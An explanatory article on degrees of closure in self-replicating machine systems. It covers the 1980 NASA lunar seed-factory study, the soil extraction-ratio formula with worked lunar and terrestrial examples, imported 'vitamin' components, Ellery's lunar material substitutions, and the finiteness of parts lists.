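# Degrees of closure in self-replicating machine systems

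## What closure means

A self-replicating machine system is a machine, or a set of machines, that builds a working copy of itself, which can do the same. Closure is the degree to which such a system can supply everything its own replication requires. The standard account dates from the summer of 1980, when NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education convened a group at the University of Santa Clara to study automation in space. Freitas and Gilbreath edited the results as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982). One team wanted a factory on the Moon that would need almost no human tending. Such a factory would eventually wear out or exhaust its ore, and unless it could build its own successor, someone would have to send a construction crew, at great cost and some danger.

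*Feasibility*, the engineering part of the study, frames the requirement for self-replication as a comparison of function with structure. The factory's output must equal or exceed everything the factory consists of and consumes. If it does not, the system cannot fully replicate on its own. If it does, replication "may be possible", a deliberately weak phrase. Applying the test means imagining the whole factory taken apart, down to the last component, and checking whether the intact factory could have made each piece. The factory fails if there is even one piece it could not have made. The comparison is made item by item, not by total output, because a surplus of castings cannot make up for a missing bearing.

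### Replication, growth and the system boundary

The NASA team began from a "unit machine", the smallest working system that can perform a given function and that would lose the function if anyone divided it further. In production, the unit machine turns useful input into useful output and stays as it was; every working machine does this. In replication it makes a complete physical copy of itself. Growth means that it adds to its own mass while keeping its original design, and repair covers any work on itself, including the replacement of subunits, that leaves the number, designed mass and complexity of the machines unchanged. (The team also listed evolution, a change in the machine's complexity.)

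These behaviours require different degrees of closure. Production requires none, because a car plant doesn't need to make car plants. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the most thorough survey of the field, put essentially all present-day industrial machinery in this class. Growth requires about as much closure as replication, because every ton that a factory adds to itself contains the same sorts of parts as the ton before. The NASA team sketched one factory that replicates as a unit and another that grows from a small start, and noticed that the two designs were converging on the same three major subsystems, for processing materials, fabricating parts and assembling them. Repair involves replacing only a few parts at a time, but over a long enough life nearly every part wears out.

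Closure can be assessed only after choosing what counts as part of the system. *First Attempt To Define A Self-Replicating System* (Bradley 1980), an appendix to the NASA study, describes a company in Muncy, Pennsylvania, with a machine shop, a foundry, a woodworking shop and a toolroom that maintained all its lathes and milling machines. Bradley thought the complex, except possibly the foundry, could duplicate itself with human assistance. His criterion was that if a shop can make every part of every machine in it, then the shop can replicate "if properly operated". Proper operation included providing the raw materials, the energy, and the instructions or hand movements for many machining, storage and assembly steps, and he noted that human labour supplied these functions. The Muncy works therefore comes close to replicating itself only if the machinists count as part of the system, since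 without them it cannot make even a washer.

The line in question is the system boundary, which decides what counts as part of the system, what as raw environment and what as an import. Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit shows how much can turn on it. According to Freitas and Merkle, the plant reached nearly complete closure in making and assembling the parts of automobiles, with ore and limestone from Ford's own mines and quarries in Michigan, coal from Ford's fields in West Virginia and Kentucky, and rubber from Ford's plantations in Brazil. For someone who draws the boundary around the company, the rubber is internal. For someone who draws it around the 1,100-acre site, the rubber is an import from another continent. (Also, what came out of the plant was cars, tractors and some naval vessels. Closure with respect to a car has little bearing on whether River Rouge could have built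 another River Rouge.)

*More Recent Developments* recounts that in 1967 the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse called the environment in which a replicator is viable its *Rahmen*, or frame. The frame includes any outside facilities that supply the replicator's raw materials, energy, information, prefabricated parts and tools. The simpler the frame a replicator needs, the more autonomous it is. Zuse proposed leaving information and control in the frame because this was the most practical course, but he admitted that people might then ask how far the result deserved to be called self-replicating.

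A claim of closure is incomplete unless it specifies whether any human operators are inside the system boundary. Evan Malone, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, wondered whether a factory in which humans carry out an AI's commands would be more or less self-replicating than one in which humans command robots. Freitas and Merkle hold that an economy that produces all of its own structure is properly self-replicating even if humans operate it by remote control. A page later, they treat a lunar factory supervised from Earth as only partially closed. These two statements are consistent if the operators are inside the boundary in the first case and outside it in the second.

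### When the environment does the work

The mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out the logic of machine reproduction in the late 1940s, imagined a machine adrift in a "sea" of spare parts. *Theoretical Background*, the historical part of the NASA study, describes the steps. The machine reads from a memory tape which part it needs, then picks up parts and throws them back until it finds the right one. When it has two parts that belong together, it joins them, and it repeats the process until a second body is complete. It then copies its own tape onto the offspring's blank tape and switches the offspring on.

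Von Neumann's machine answered an old objection, that a self-replicating machine would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain a description of that description, and so on without end. It avoids this regress by using its tape in two ways, first as instructions to follow and then as an object to copy. But von Neumann set closure aside by assuming that the parts were freely available and already highly finished. He knew that the choice of parts mattered. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's 2020 history of the subject, quotes his 1949 warning that with parts too large "you lose the problem at the moment of defining it", while with parts too small one gets bogged down in questions that come before the problem.

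The NASA team described a row of identical industrial robots, all complete except that only the first has its fuse. The first robot takes a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which starts up as an exact duplicate. The first robot has in some sense reproduced, but this is hardly an achievement in replication, because whoever built the row had already done everything difficult. The team put these robots at one end of a scale of how much of the work a machine does to copy itself. At the other end is a machine that could copy itself from a plasma containing all isotopes in equal amounts. A virus that infects bacteria belongs near the robots, because it injects only its DNA and the bacterium's machinery does the manufacturing.

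Replication comes in degrees, depending on how much order the surroundings already contain. The NASA team suggested measuring its difficulty by the length of the shortest program that can carry it out. In 1961 the engineer Marcel Golay estimated, as Freitas and Merkle report, that a machine that assembles a copy of itself entirely from parts supplied in bins needs about 1,500 bits of built-in structure. For a lunar factory that starts from soil, the NASA team estimated no more than roughly 10<sup>12</sup> bits. Neither number is precise and the two methods differ, but the gap of nearly nine orders of magnitude gives some idea of how much less built-in structure a machine needs when its parts are supplied ready-made.

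The first replicators anyone built were near the easy end of the range. In 1957 the geneticist Lionel Penrose put two kinds of wooden block into a channel and shook it. Loose blocks never linked up by themselves, but after he added a linked pair as a seed, the blocks that collided with it formed more pairs of the same kind. In 1958 the chemist Homer Jacobson built a similar system from model railway cars, which selected other cars and diverted them onto a siding to form a copy of the original two-car "organism". Jacobson wrote that his models were simple assemblies of complex parts, whereas living things are complex assemblies of simple ones.

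Freitas and Merkle insist that using ready-made parts is not "cheating", since nearly all known replicators, humans included, depend on inputs they cannot synthesise. *The Next Evolution*, a chapter of a 2020 history, holds that no system reproduces itself independently of its environment, and that a machine that leaves more of the work to its surroundings can be simpler but can reproduce in fewer places. That seems right, and it means that dependence is not in itself a defect. What matters is whether the place where the machine must operate contains what it depends on. The fuse-inserting robot, for example, can replicate until it reaches the end of the row, where its supply of ready-made parts runs out.

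In 1956 the mathematician Edward F. Moore proposed "artificial living plants", machines that would draw their materials from air, water and soil instead of a stock room, and their energy from sunlight. He advised engineers to keep the list of materials as short as possible, which Freitas and Merkle regard as very nearly anticipating closure engineering. A year later Zuse described a workshop with enough different machines to make every machine in it, and asked what the simplest initial workshop would be from which a complete industrial plant could grow. Such a starting set of equipment is now called a seed. Freitas attempted the first quantitative closure analysis in 1979–80, for a self-reproducing space probe, and the NASA study followed immediately. Interest revived in the 1990s with the prospect of molecular nanotechnology. By 2004 the literature was large, but Freitas and Merkle found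 only a few later attempts at closure analysis in it. Most of these focused on whether the right materials were present, with less attention to quantities or to anything other than materials. In 2020, *The Next Evolution* still called a physical general-purpose replicator with full material closure "a distant dream".

The NASA team also proposed a way of getting there by stages, in four phases.

In Phase A, people supply a robot arm with parts and subassemblies. The arm assembles a duplicate of itself, copies its program into the duplicate and turns it on. The duplicate must then build a third robot in the same way. The team called this second construction the Fertility Test. The test is sensible because a duplicate might work but be unable to replicate.

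Phase B supplies more kinds of parts so that the robot can assemble useful products as well as robots. Strictly speaking, this does not increase closure, because the environment now provides more than before.

The hard part begins in Phase C, when the robot receives only industrial feedstock, such as metal ingots, bars and sheets, and has to fabricate the parts itself. This requires fabrication machines, and the system must be able to make the parts for those too. In Phase D, the system receives only minerals, ores and soils as they occur in nature. It must extract every element, alloy and process chemical it uses, and must also be able to build the processing machines that do this. The team expected Phase D to be the hardest.

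*Feasibility* describes four phases that increase closure only in matter. None of them removes the outside power supply, and humans write the first robot's program.

### Five kinds of closure, and vitamins

Closure can be divided into five requirements. A system has material closure if it can obtain every element and material it needs, in usable form, from the local environment. It has parts closure if it can make and assemble every part of every machine in the system. It has energy closure if it can supply the power that replication needs and build the copy's power plant. It has information closure if it holds all the designs, process recipes and know-how that replication requires. It has control closure if it can sense, decide and act in every process without outside operators.

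The 1980 scheme had three kinds of closure rather than five. The team asked whether a system could manipulate matter in all the ways self-construction requires, whether it could generate enough energy in the proper form, and whether it could command and control all the processes. Parts closure appeared as an example of the general problem, and control came under information. Separating control from information is a later refinement, but the 2004 survey lends it support. In mapping the design choices open to a builder of replicators, Freitas and Merkle listed control, information and substrate (the materials and energy that the environment provides) as distinct inputs.

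The split is useful in practice because the two kinds of gap need different fixes. A lunar factory might hold a complete set of designs in its computer but stand idle until somebody on Earth drives its robots, and more storage would not help it. Another might run its daily operations without help but stop because nobody recorded how to make a particular alloy, a problem that better robots would not solve.

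A vitamin, in the engineering sense, is a component that a replicating system needs but cannot make and must import. The term comes from nutrition. Humans cannot make vitamin C, which most other vertebrates synthesise, so they must take it in from outside. Freitas and Merkle call this the classic example of self-replication without complete materials closure. The NASA team's candidates were microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to manufacture. The team also used the word a little loosely for items that a factory might make but that would be cheaper to ship from Earth. If the shipments stop, a factory that imported bearings to save money can start making them, at some expense, but a factory with no means of making them cannot.

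What counts as a vitamin also depends on the place. Freitas and Merkle describe gut bacteria from which genetic engineers removed the gene for making thymidine, a building block of DNA. In the gut, where thymidine occurs naturally, the bacteria survive. Outside it they die within 72 hours. The organism is the same in both places, and its surroundings settle whether the missing gene is fatal. (Here the dependence was intentional, as a safety measure.)

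A fully closed replicator still exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings. One on the Moon, for example, would take in sunlight and soil. It would count as closed because it gets what it needs from its own surroundings and manages those flows itself, with no deliveries from outside. The NASA team quoted an objection that a truly isolated system, which exchanges no matter, energy or information, could not replicate without violating the laws of thermodynamics. The team agreed, but distinguished closure from isolation. A factory that turns loose soil into an ordered machine must be thermodynamically open, because it has to take in energy and get rid of waste heat. Freitas and Merkle add that the objection may apply only to systems without stores on board. An isolated machine with a full warehouse and a charged battery could presumably make some copies before it ran out.

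### The lunar seed factory

Most of the study's calculations rest on a design for a factory that grows from a 100-ton seed. After landing, the seed spends about a year unpacking itself into a disk 120 metres across. Five paving robots melt lunar soil into a floor of basalt slabs, and mining robots strip soil from a ring-shaped pit around the site and haul it in. Chemical processing sectors extract the elements, fabrication sectors cast parts and finish them with lasers, and assembly sectors build machines from the parts. A central computer controls the factory, and a canopy of solar cells powers it. The team assumed that the seed could make 100 tons of its own components in each working year, and so replicate in one year. The subsystem estimates in *Feasibility* total between 63 and 146 tons, with a power demand between 0.47 and 11.5 megawatts. The 100-ton figure is therefore an assumption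 consistent with the estimates, and the team chose it partly because it was very roughly the lunar payload of four Apollo missions. The team described the numbers as crude and the design as a proof of principle.

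## Material closure

The lunar seed has to build 100 tons of machinery a year from the soil around it. Almost every element occurs in that soil, but most only in traces, so a factory that needs half a ton of a rare element may have to dig up a small hill to get it. Material closure therefore depends partly on how much soil the factory can dig. Freitas and Zachary (1981) developed a way to calculate this, and Freitas and Gilbreath included it in the NASA report.

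### The extraction ratio

The calculation uses three numbers for each element, n. O<sub>n</sub> is the element's share of the finished machine by mass. I<sub>n</sub> is its share of the soil. E<sub>n</sub> is the extraction efficiency, the fraction of the element in the soil that the processing plant recovers. A kilogram of soil therefore yields E<sub>n</sub> × I<sub>n</sub> kilograms of the element, while a kilogram of machine needs O<sub>n</sub> kilograms. Dividing the need by the yield gives the extraction ratio, the kilograms of soil that the factory must process to get enough of element n for one kilogram of machine:

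R<sub>n</sub> = O<sub>n</sub> / (E<sub>n</sub> × I<sub>n</sub>)

If R<sub>n</sub> is 1, a kilogram of soil yields exactly as much of element n as a kilogram of machine needs. If it is 10, the factory needs ten kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machine, either because the element is rarer or because the machine uses more of it.

The total amount of digging depends on how the factory processes the soil. In serial processing, the factory extracts every useful element from the same batch, one after another, so R for the whole machine is the largest of the R<sub>n</sub>. In parallel processing, it extracts one element from each batch and discards the rest, so R is the sum of the R<sub>n</sub>. Freitas and Zachary assumed serial processing, which requires less digging. A single R<sub>n</sub> can be less than 1, but R for a complete machine cannot, because the machine can't weigh more than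 the soil it came from.

For a chosen value of R, closure is the share of the machine that that much soil can supply. If R is at least R<sub>n</sub>, the factory has all it needs of element n, and the element's contribution to closure, C<sub>n</sub>, equals its full share, O<sub>n</sub>. If R is smaller, the factory has only the fraction R/R<sub>n</sub> of what it needs, and C<sub>n</sub> = O<sub>n</sub> × R/R<sub>n</sub>. The total closure C is the sum of the C<sub>n</sub> and reaches 100% only when R reaches the largest R<sub>n</sub>.

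The example below uses a hypothetical machine made mostly of iron and aluminium, with some silicon and a little copper for the wiring. The soil figures are NASA averages for the lunar maria, the dark basalt plains, and the efficiency is 0.93 for every element, as in the original study.

| Element | Share of machine | Share of soil | R<sub>n</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 70% | 13.2% | 5.7 |
| Aluminium | 20% | 6.8% | 3.2 |
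| Silicon | 9.5% | 20.4% | 0.5 |
| Copper | 0.5% | 14.4 parts per million | 373 |

At R = 2 the factory has all the silicon it needs but is short of everything else, and closure is 47%. At R = 5.7 it has enough iron as well as aluminium and silicon, and closure is 99.5%. From there on only copper is missing, and each further kilogram of soil yields about 13 milligrams of it. Full closure requires R = 373. For 100 tons of machinery that means processing 37,300 tons of soil instead of 570, and all the factory gets for the difference is half a ton of copper. (Parallel processing would raise the total only slightly, to 383, because copper dominates the sum.)

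Stopping at 99.5% closure is not workable, because the missing 0.5% is the wiring. The half ton of copper can be sent from Earth as a vitamin, or the designer can use aluminium wire, which brings R for full closure back down to 5.7.

### The price of the last tenth

Freitas and Gilbreath give results for three compositions. The first contains 84 elements in the proportions the United States consumed between 1972 and 1976, on the theory that the country was the world's largest factory. The second, "demandite", has 28 elements and is an imaginary average of all the nonrenewable resources people use, apart from fuels. The third is an estimate for the lunar factory, which the team deliberately limited to 18 elements. All three pass 90% closure at an R somewhere between 2 and 14. The final column below gives the R for full closure divided by each end of that range.

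| Composition | Elements | R for full closure | Multiple of the R for 90% closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industrial mix | 84 | 2,984 | 213 to 1,492 |
| Demandite | 28 | 1,631 | 117 to 816 |
| Lunar factory | 18 | 45 | 3 to 23 |

Freitas and Zachary wrote that the last step to full closure costs one to four orders of magnitude more raw material. The NASA report has one to three. The numbers support the NASA version, since even the largest multiple in the table is only slightly above three orders of magnitude, and the smallest is less than one. A step of four orders would need a full-closure ratio of at least 20,000. (The online text of the 1981 paper comes from an earlier draft, so the later figure may simply be a correction.)

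The four may have come from the human body, which the NASA team plotted on the same chart for comparison, with full closure at R = 107,527. That number looks like a mistake, because the formula gives exactly that value for a body that is 0.02% iodine, with iodine at 2 parts per billion in the soil, and real bodies contain several hundred times less iodine. With a realistic iodine figure, hydrogen would probably set the limit instead, at an R of around 2,000.

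The figure of 45 for the lunar factory should also be treated with caution. *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, an appendix to the NASA study (LMF stands for Lunar Manufacturing Facility), starts from a trial value of R = 40 and calculates how much of each element a 100-ton seed could extract at that ratio. For nitrogen, the result is 400 kilograms. If the factory is then assumed to need that amount, the formula gives R = 45 for nitrogen, the highest value for any of the scarce elements on the list. This may be a coincidence. But if the team arrived at 45 this way, the figure mostly reflects the trial value, adjusted for slightly different soil data, and isn't independent evidence that the factory can close at so low a ratio. The general pattern doesn't depend on this figure, because the copper example shows the same long tail using only the formula and the soil table.

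A factory with a high extraction ratio needs either more machinery or more time. Most of the earlier plant designs compared in the appendix weigh between 140 and 600 tons for every kilogram of soil they process per second. At R = 40, a 100-ton factory that replicates in a year must process 4,000 tons of soil, or about 0.13 kilograms per second, so its chemical plant would weigh between 18 and 78 tons. That fits within the factory's total mass, though only just at the upper end. If the same scaling holds at R = 2,984, the plant would weigh between 1,300 and 5,700 tons. The factory could instead keep the smaller plant and take about 75 years to make each copy. The appendix gives a replication time of 100 to 1,000 years for a factory that extracts all 84 elements. It also cites an earlier design by Freitas that processed asteroid material, had an R of 26,800 and needed 500 years to replicate.

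The NASA team concluded that an R between 10 and 100 was plausible for a factory with full closure and a one-year replication time. Above 100, the plant can't process soil fast enough, and below 10 it doesn't recover enough hydrogen, carbon, boron and chlorine. Several lunar processing designs from the 1970s had ratios of 1.1 to 1.7, but they extracted just half a dozen abundant elements, and the team did not expect them to exceed 60–90% closure.

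Freitas and Gilbreath concluded that it may well be cheaper to stop at 90–95% closure and import the rest. They also concluded that where full closure is necessary, engineers have to design the machine to use elements that are common in the soil and easy to extract.

### Where the method falls short

The formula is based on elements and ignores the processing needed to turn them into usable materials. A kilogram of iron has the same R<sub>n</sub> whether it becomes a counterweight or a spring. Silicon in a computer chip counts the same as silicon in a floor slab, although the chip needs extremely pure silicon. Conversely, the paving robots cast slabs directly from molten soil without extraction, so a factory with many basalt parts may need less processing than its elemental composition suggests.

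Using a single efficiency of 0.93 for every element is another weak point. One of the two studies behind that figure concerns the production of aluminium, titanium, iron, magnesium and oxygen, which are all abundant in lunar soil, but Freitas and Zachary also applied the figure to elements present at a few parts per billion. Since R<sub>n</sub> varies inversely with E<sub>n</sub>, the error could be large. If a real plant recovered only 10% of the copper, the example machine would need R = 3,472 instead of 373. Recovery may fall below 93% even for sodium, which is far more common than copper. The method suggested in the appendix is to roast minerals until sodium oxide boils off, but at most about 70% of the oxide may have evaporated by 1,800 kelvin.

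The formula also leaves out the equipment and energy that each extraction step requires. Metallic iron, for example, makes up about 0.5% of lunar soil, and a magnet can pull it straight out of the hopper. The other 95% or so of the iron is in minerals, and extracting it takes acid, tanks, pumps and electrolytic cells. A factory that relied on magnets alone would need an R of about 150 for the example machine's iron, against 5.7 for a factory that could also break down the minerals. The magnet-only factory would dig 26 times as much soil but have a much simpler plant. A designer might reasonably prefer it, but the factory with the lower R looks better on paper because the calculation leaves out the acid plant.

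For some products, the main obstacle to closure is the equipment needed to make them, which R does not measure. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) describes nearly full closure as vastly easier than full closure because chip-making requires heavy, high-technology machinery that would absorb much of an industry's resources each time it replicated.

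A plant also needs reagents, the chemicals it uses to extract other materials. With perfect recycling, each new factory would need only one initial stock, but real plants lose some of their reagents. The simplest correction is to add the amount lost per kilogram of machine, L<sub>n</sub>, to the amount the machine contains, O<sub>n</sub>, which gives R<sub>n</sub> = (O<sub>n</sub> + L<sub>n</sub>) / (E<sub>n</sub> × I<sub>n</sub>). This makes hardly any difference for an element like iron. For hydrogen, which is rare on the Moon and goes into nearly every acid the lunar factory uses, it may determine whether the factory can reach closure.

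The 18-element factory achieves full closure on paper, but the appendix's hydrogen budget leaves a margin of only 5%. At R = 40 the seed can extract about 200 kilograms of hydrogen in a year. Two-thirds of this goes into the 700 kilograms of water and 300 kilograms of ammonia the seed needs. The rest covers sulphuric acid, nitric acid, hydrofluoric acid, a few other compounds, and a 10-kilogram allowance for spillage. According to the appendix, a major leak could seriously jeopardise the factory. The suggested remedies are to redesign the chemistry, dig more soil, look for hydrogen-rich soil, accept slower replication, or import a little hydrogen from Earth, though importing hydrogen would mean giving up full closure.

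### Choosing elements to suit the soil

The appendix is more convincing on whether the factory can make every substance it needs, a question that comes before quantity. The team began with a short list of elements for structures, ceramics, electronics and magnets. They added the chemicals needed to produce those elements, then the chemicals needed to produce those chemicals, and continued until nothing new appeared. The final list had 18 elements, 12 minerals or mineral types and 11 additional process chemicals.

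Boron is an example of how the list grew. The factory uses boron only to adjust the electrical properties of silicon, and 4 kilograms would be more than enough for a 100-ton seed. But extracting it adds sulphuric acid to the list, recovering the sulphur afterwards takes calcium chloride, and purifying the boron takes chlorine. Beyond that, the chain happens to need only substances already present. Industry on Earth traditionally made sulphuric acid with a platinum catalyst and later with vanadium pentoxide, but platinum and vanadium are rare on the Moon, so the team substituted iron oxide or powdered ceramic, which also work. For nitric acid they chose an eighteenth-century method that needs no platinum, in which nitrogen and oxygen pass through an electric arc. The arc yields at best 2.5% nitric oxide and wastes a great deal of energy.

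This is element substitution, which usually sacrifices some performance or efficiency. The team's list of 18 elements does not include copper, nickel, tungsten or platinum.

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, has taken the approach furthest. In *Lunar Demandite*, Ellery (2022) started with the typical mass breakdown of a robotic spacecraft, reasoning that all space systems are variations on one, and looked for a lunar material for each function.

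| Function | Share of mass | Lunar materials |
|---|---|---|
| Structures under tension | 25% | Wrought iron, aluminium |
| Power system | 20% | Lenses with thermionic converters, flywheels |
| Active electronics | 12% | Vacuum tubes of nickel, tungsten, kovar and silica glass |
| Optics | 11% | Polished nickel or aluminium, silica glass |
| Electrical wire | 7% | Aluminium, nickel, iron-nickel-cobalt alloys |
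| Magnetic materials for actuators | 5% | Ferrite, silicon steel, permalloy |
| Sensors | 5% | Resistance wire, quartz, selenium |
| Heat-resistant parts | 4% | Tungsten, alumina |

(Kovar is an alloy of iron, nickel and cobalt, and permalloy one of nickel and iron. The remaining 11% consists of insulation, radiators, heat-conducting straps and hard parts, for which ceramics, glass and aluminium will mostly do.)

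Many of the substitutions exploit conditions on the Moon. Iron doesn't rust in a vacuum, so structural steel doesn't need chromium or zinc. Calcium would quickly oxidise in air, but on the Moon it could serve as wire. Carbon is scarce, so Ellery proposes either silicones, whose backbone is silicon and oxygen, or no plastics at all, with glass cloth for insulation. He would also make cutting tools from alumina instead of carbide. He replaces rare-earth magnets with an older aluminium-nickel-cobalt type. That alloy normally contains 4% copper, which he assumes the makers can leave out without much loss. Where a process needs a scarce reagent such as chlorine, the factory would import a stock from Earth and recycle it.

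Ellery concludes that lunar resources can supply all the major functional systems of a spacecraft. This seems plausible as a claim about which materials exist. But he leaves for later work the impurities that would pass from the minerals into the metals, and the effect of leaving out alloying elements that the Moon lacks. He also says that the required throughput of each material is still to be determined, so his list of materials does not yet amount to quantitative closure.

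Mare soil contains 40 parts per million of cobalt and about 0.36 parts per million of tungsten. By the extraction formula, a machine that was 1% cobalt would need an R of about 267, and one with just 0.01% tungsten would need about 300. Ellery's machine avoids copper, but it has much the same problem with these metals if it has to get them from ordinary soil. His solution is to use nickel-iron meteorites, which contain nickel and cobalt as metal and often include small particles of tungsten. Researchers think that asteroid material of this kind survives in certain craters. If it does, and the factory can reach it, the factory can get these metals without processing large amounts of soil. If not, it has to import tungsten and cobalt as vitamins or dig far more soil. This is the weakest point in the argument, and settling it requires exploring the craters, since chemistry can't show whether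 the material is there.

In *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods*, Ellery (2020) applied the same thinking to replication by restricting a lunar self-replicator to engineering materials that are easy to extract on the Moon. He also reported progress on 3D-printed electric motors, which he treats as the critical component because mining machines, machine tools and assembly robots all need them to move. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) concerns the search for traces of alien machines. Ellery argues that self-replicating probes would move through the Galaxy by following material with enough heavy elements, and that the Moon would suit them as a manufacturing base. The reasoning is speculative, but it uses material closure to predict where a replicator would stop, based on what it must contain.

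Other proposals simplify the machines more drastically. In *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023), most of the equipment consists of mechanical automata that robots build on the asteroid with eighteenth- and nineteenth-century processes. Mechanical computing is slow, but unlike semiconductors, it tolerates impure materials and imprecise dimensions. The design takes 95–99% of its material from the asteroid and the rest from onboard supplies. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* proposes that the first machines on site build cruder successors from poor materials, and that later generations improve on those. This approach postpones the need for the full list of elements but doesn't remove it.

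### Ores on Earth

All of these results depend on the soil as much as on the machine, and mare soil is a poor source of copper. On Earth, geological processes have concentrated many elements into ores. The mineral kernite, a common source of boron, is about 16% boron by mass. Mare soil contains less than 5 parts per million of boron, so pure kernite is more than 30,000 times richer.

The example machine requires far less digging with such deposits. Suppose the factory has iron ore with 60% iron, bauxite with 25% aluminium, quartz sand, and copper ore with 0.6% copper, roughly the grades that mining companies work with. At the same efficiency of 0.93, the extraction ratios are 1.3 for iron, 0.9 for aluminium, 0.2 for silicon and 0.9 for copper. Each ore supplies one main element, so the parallel rule applies and the ratios are added, giving a total of about 3.2, compared with 373 on the Moon.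 Copper still accounts for more than a quarter of the digging, but it no longer prevents closure. A factory on Earth can therefore use many more elements than a lunar one, and its designers have less reason to give up copper wire or platinum catalysts.

Those ores don't lie next to each other, however. The lunar factory digs everything from one ring-shaped pit, whereas the factory on Earth needs four mines linked by ships or railways, all of which must be inside the system boundary for the system to count as closed. The figure of 3.2 also excludes any barren rock that covers the ore. A rich ore can still be hard to process. Ellery points out that processing plants on Earth have to concentrate nickel ore, smelt it and separate the metals with solvents, whereas the nickel in a meteorite is already metal.

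Ore grades also change. If the copper content of the available ore falls by half, the extraction ratio for copper doubles. The NASA team gave the gradual depletion of high-grade ores as one of its reasons for looking to the Moon. Scrap lowers this ratio. An old power cable is nearly pure copper, so a machine system that started among the remains of an industrial economy would have a richer source of copper than any mine until it used up the scrap.

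## Parts closure

Under the take-apart test in *Feasibility*, a factory has parts closure if it can make every item in the pile from feedstock such as ingots, bars, sheet and wire. *The Next Evolution* calls the same property production closure. The computer scientist Michael Arbib called it the "fixed point problem of components", presumably because the parts a closed factory makes have to be the same as the parts it is made of.

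The test applies to the set of machines, so no single machine has to pass it. A lathe with no attachments cannot make every part of a lathe, although Bradley reports that a member of the NASA Advisory Council once argued that a lathe can produce a lathe if properly operated. The lathe can make round objects and screw threads, but its own parts also include flat surfaces, grooves and clusters of parallel holes, which are made with a milling machine and a jig borer (a precise drilling machine). The three machines together can make far more of a lathe than the lathe can alone. Freitas and Merkle likewise expect that a factory could make all of its own parts even if none of its machines could copy itself.

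The inventory has to include everything the factory wears out or uses up, such as cutting tools, gauges, moulds and coolant, as well as the parts found by taking it apart. A grinding machine holds one wheel at a time, but it may wear out fifty in the course of making a second factory. A copy that could not replace its wheels would work only until the first one failed. The lunar factory casts most of its parts in plaster moulds and breaks them afterwards. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, another appendix to the NASA study, estimates that it would need 2,600 kilograms of plaster in circulation and 483 kilograms of water to set it, none of which ends up in a machine.

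According to the appendix, a rigorous proof of parts closure would require listing every type and size of part in the seed, with the number of each, and showing that the factory can make them all in those numbers within a year. The team thought this would take tens of thousands of hours of work even for a simple system, and did not attempt it. Instead, they argued from a list of common classes of part, such as bolts, shafts, springs, gaskets and hoses. Industry uses perhaps 300 distinct fabrication processes, but the team thought four could make most of these parts: plaster casting, vapour deposition for thin metal sheet, extrusion for basalt fibre, and a laser for cutting and finishing. This is a reasonable argument that parts closure is plausible, but a class of parts includes both easy and difficult members. For example, a factory that can cast a wheel for a cart may be unable to make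 one for a clock.

### What a ball bearing needs

Ball bearings were among the NASA team's likely vitamins. A bearing has an inner ring, an outer ring, a set of balls and a cage that keeps the balls apart. To make the balls, a heading machine cuts steel wire into short pieces and squeezes each piece between two dies. A furnace hardens the rough balls, a grinder rounds them, and a lapping machine polishes them with fine abrasive. The rings need a lathe, a furnace and a different grinder, and the cage needs a press.

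Each of these machines has its own parts list. The dies have to be harder than the wire, so the factory needs tool steel and a way to shape it. The furnace needs a heat-resistant lining, a heating element and a thermometer. The grinder needs abrasive wheels, which require a mill to crush the abrasive and a kiln to bond the grains together. The gauge that checks the balls has to be more accurate than the balls, so it needs a reference standard. One small part has added about a dozen machines to the factory, and most of them contain parts that were not already on the list.

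Some of these requirements are circular. The factory needs the grinder to make ball bearings, but the grinder's spindle may itself run in ball bearings. This is not a problem if the seed includes the first set of bearings and each grinder can make bearings at least as accurate as its own. If the new bearings are slightly worse, quality will decline with each generation.

The appendix discusses the same worry about lasers, whose mirrors have to be very accurate. It reports a suggestion that a laser could finish a rough mirror accurately enough for use in its own construction, but this would need a demonstration. The appendix puts the accuracy of laser cutting at about 0.01 millimetres per centimetre, which is close to the wavelength of a carbon dioxide laser's light, and a mirror has to be much more accurate than that. The team acknowledged that they could not yet settle the question of parts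 closure for the laser.

The lunar factory's four processes probably can't make a good ball bearing. Plaster casting is accurate to about 0.1 millimetres on small parts, and the laser is perhaps ten times more accurate, but a bearing ball typically has to be round to within about a thousandth of a millimetre. The designer can either add a grinder and everything it needs, or use a bushing, a plain sleeve in which the shaft turns. A bushing has more friction but needs none of the machinery for making balls. The appendix's examples of common parts include bushings but not ball bearings. One of the appendix's design rules is to specify no more accuracy than a part needs, because looser tolerances allow simpler processes and make closure easier.

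### Whether the list ends

If every new machine needs parts that need further machines, the list might never end. *Feasibility* gives a condition for when it does. Let N<sub>0</sub> be the number of kinds of part in the initial design, and let m be the average number of new kinds that the factory must add in order to make each kind. Only kinds that are not yet on the list count towards m, and a thousand identical screws are one kind. The initial parts need mN<sub>0</sub> new kinds, which in turn need m<sup>2</sup>N<sub>0</sub>, and so on. If m is less than 1, the total is finite:

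N = N<sub>0</sub> × (1 + m + m<sup>2</sup> + …) = N<sub>0</sub> / (1 − m)

If m is 1 or more, each round adds at least as many new kinds of part as the round before, so the factory can never reach closure. The table shows what happens to a design that starts with 1,000 kinds of part.

| m | Added in round 1 | Added in round 10 | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 1 | 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 900 | 349 | 10,000 |
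| 0.99 | 990 | 904 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | No limit |

The total is very sensitive to m when m is near 1. Increasing m from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the total from 50,000 to 100,000. *Feasibility* does not estimate m for any real factory, so the formula gives a condition for closure but does not show that any factory meets it.

The formula also wrongly assumes that m stays constant. Later machines reuse parts already on the list. The first grinder adds a motor, a spindle, a slide and a wheel, but the second uses mostly the same parts. As the list grows, a smaller share of what each part needs is new, so m falls. In any existing technology, m must eventually fall to zero because there is nothing left to add. The list therefore ends even if m starts well above 1.

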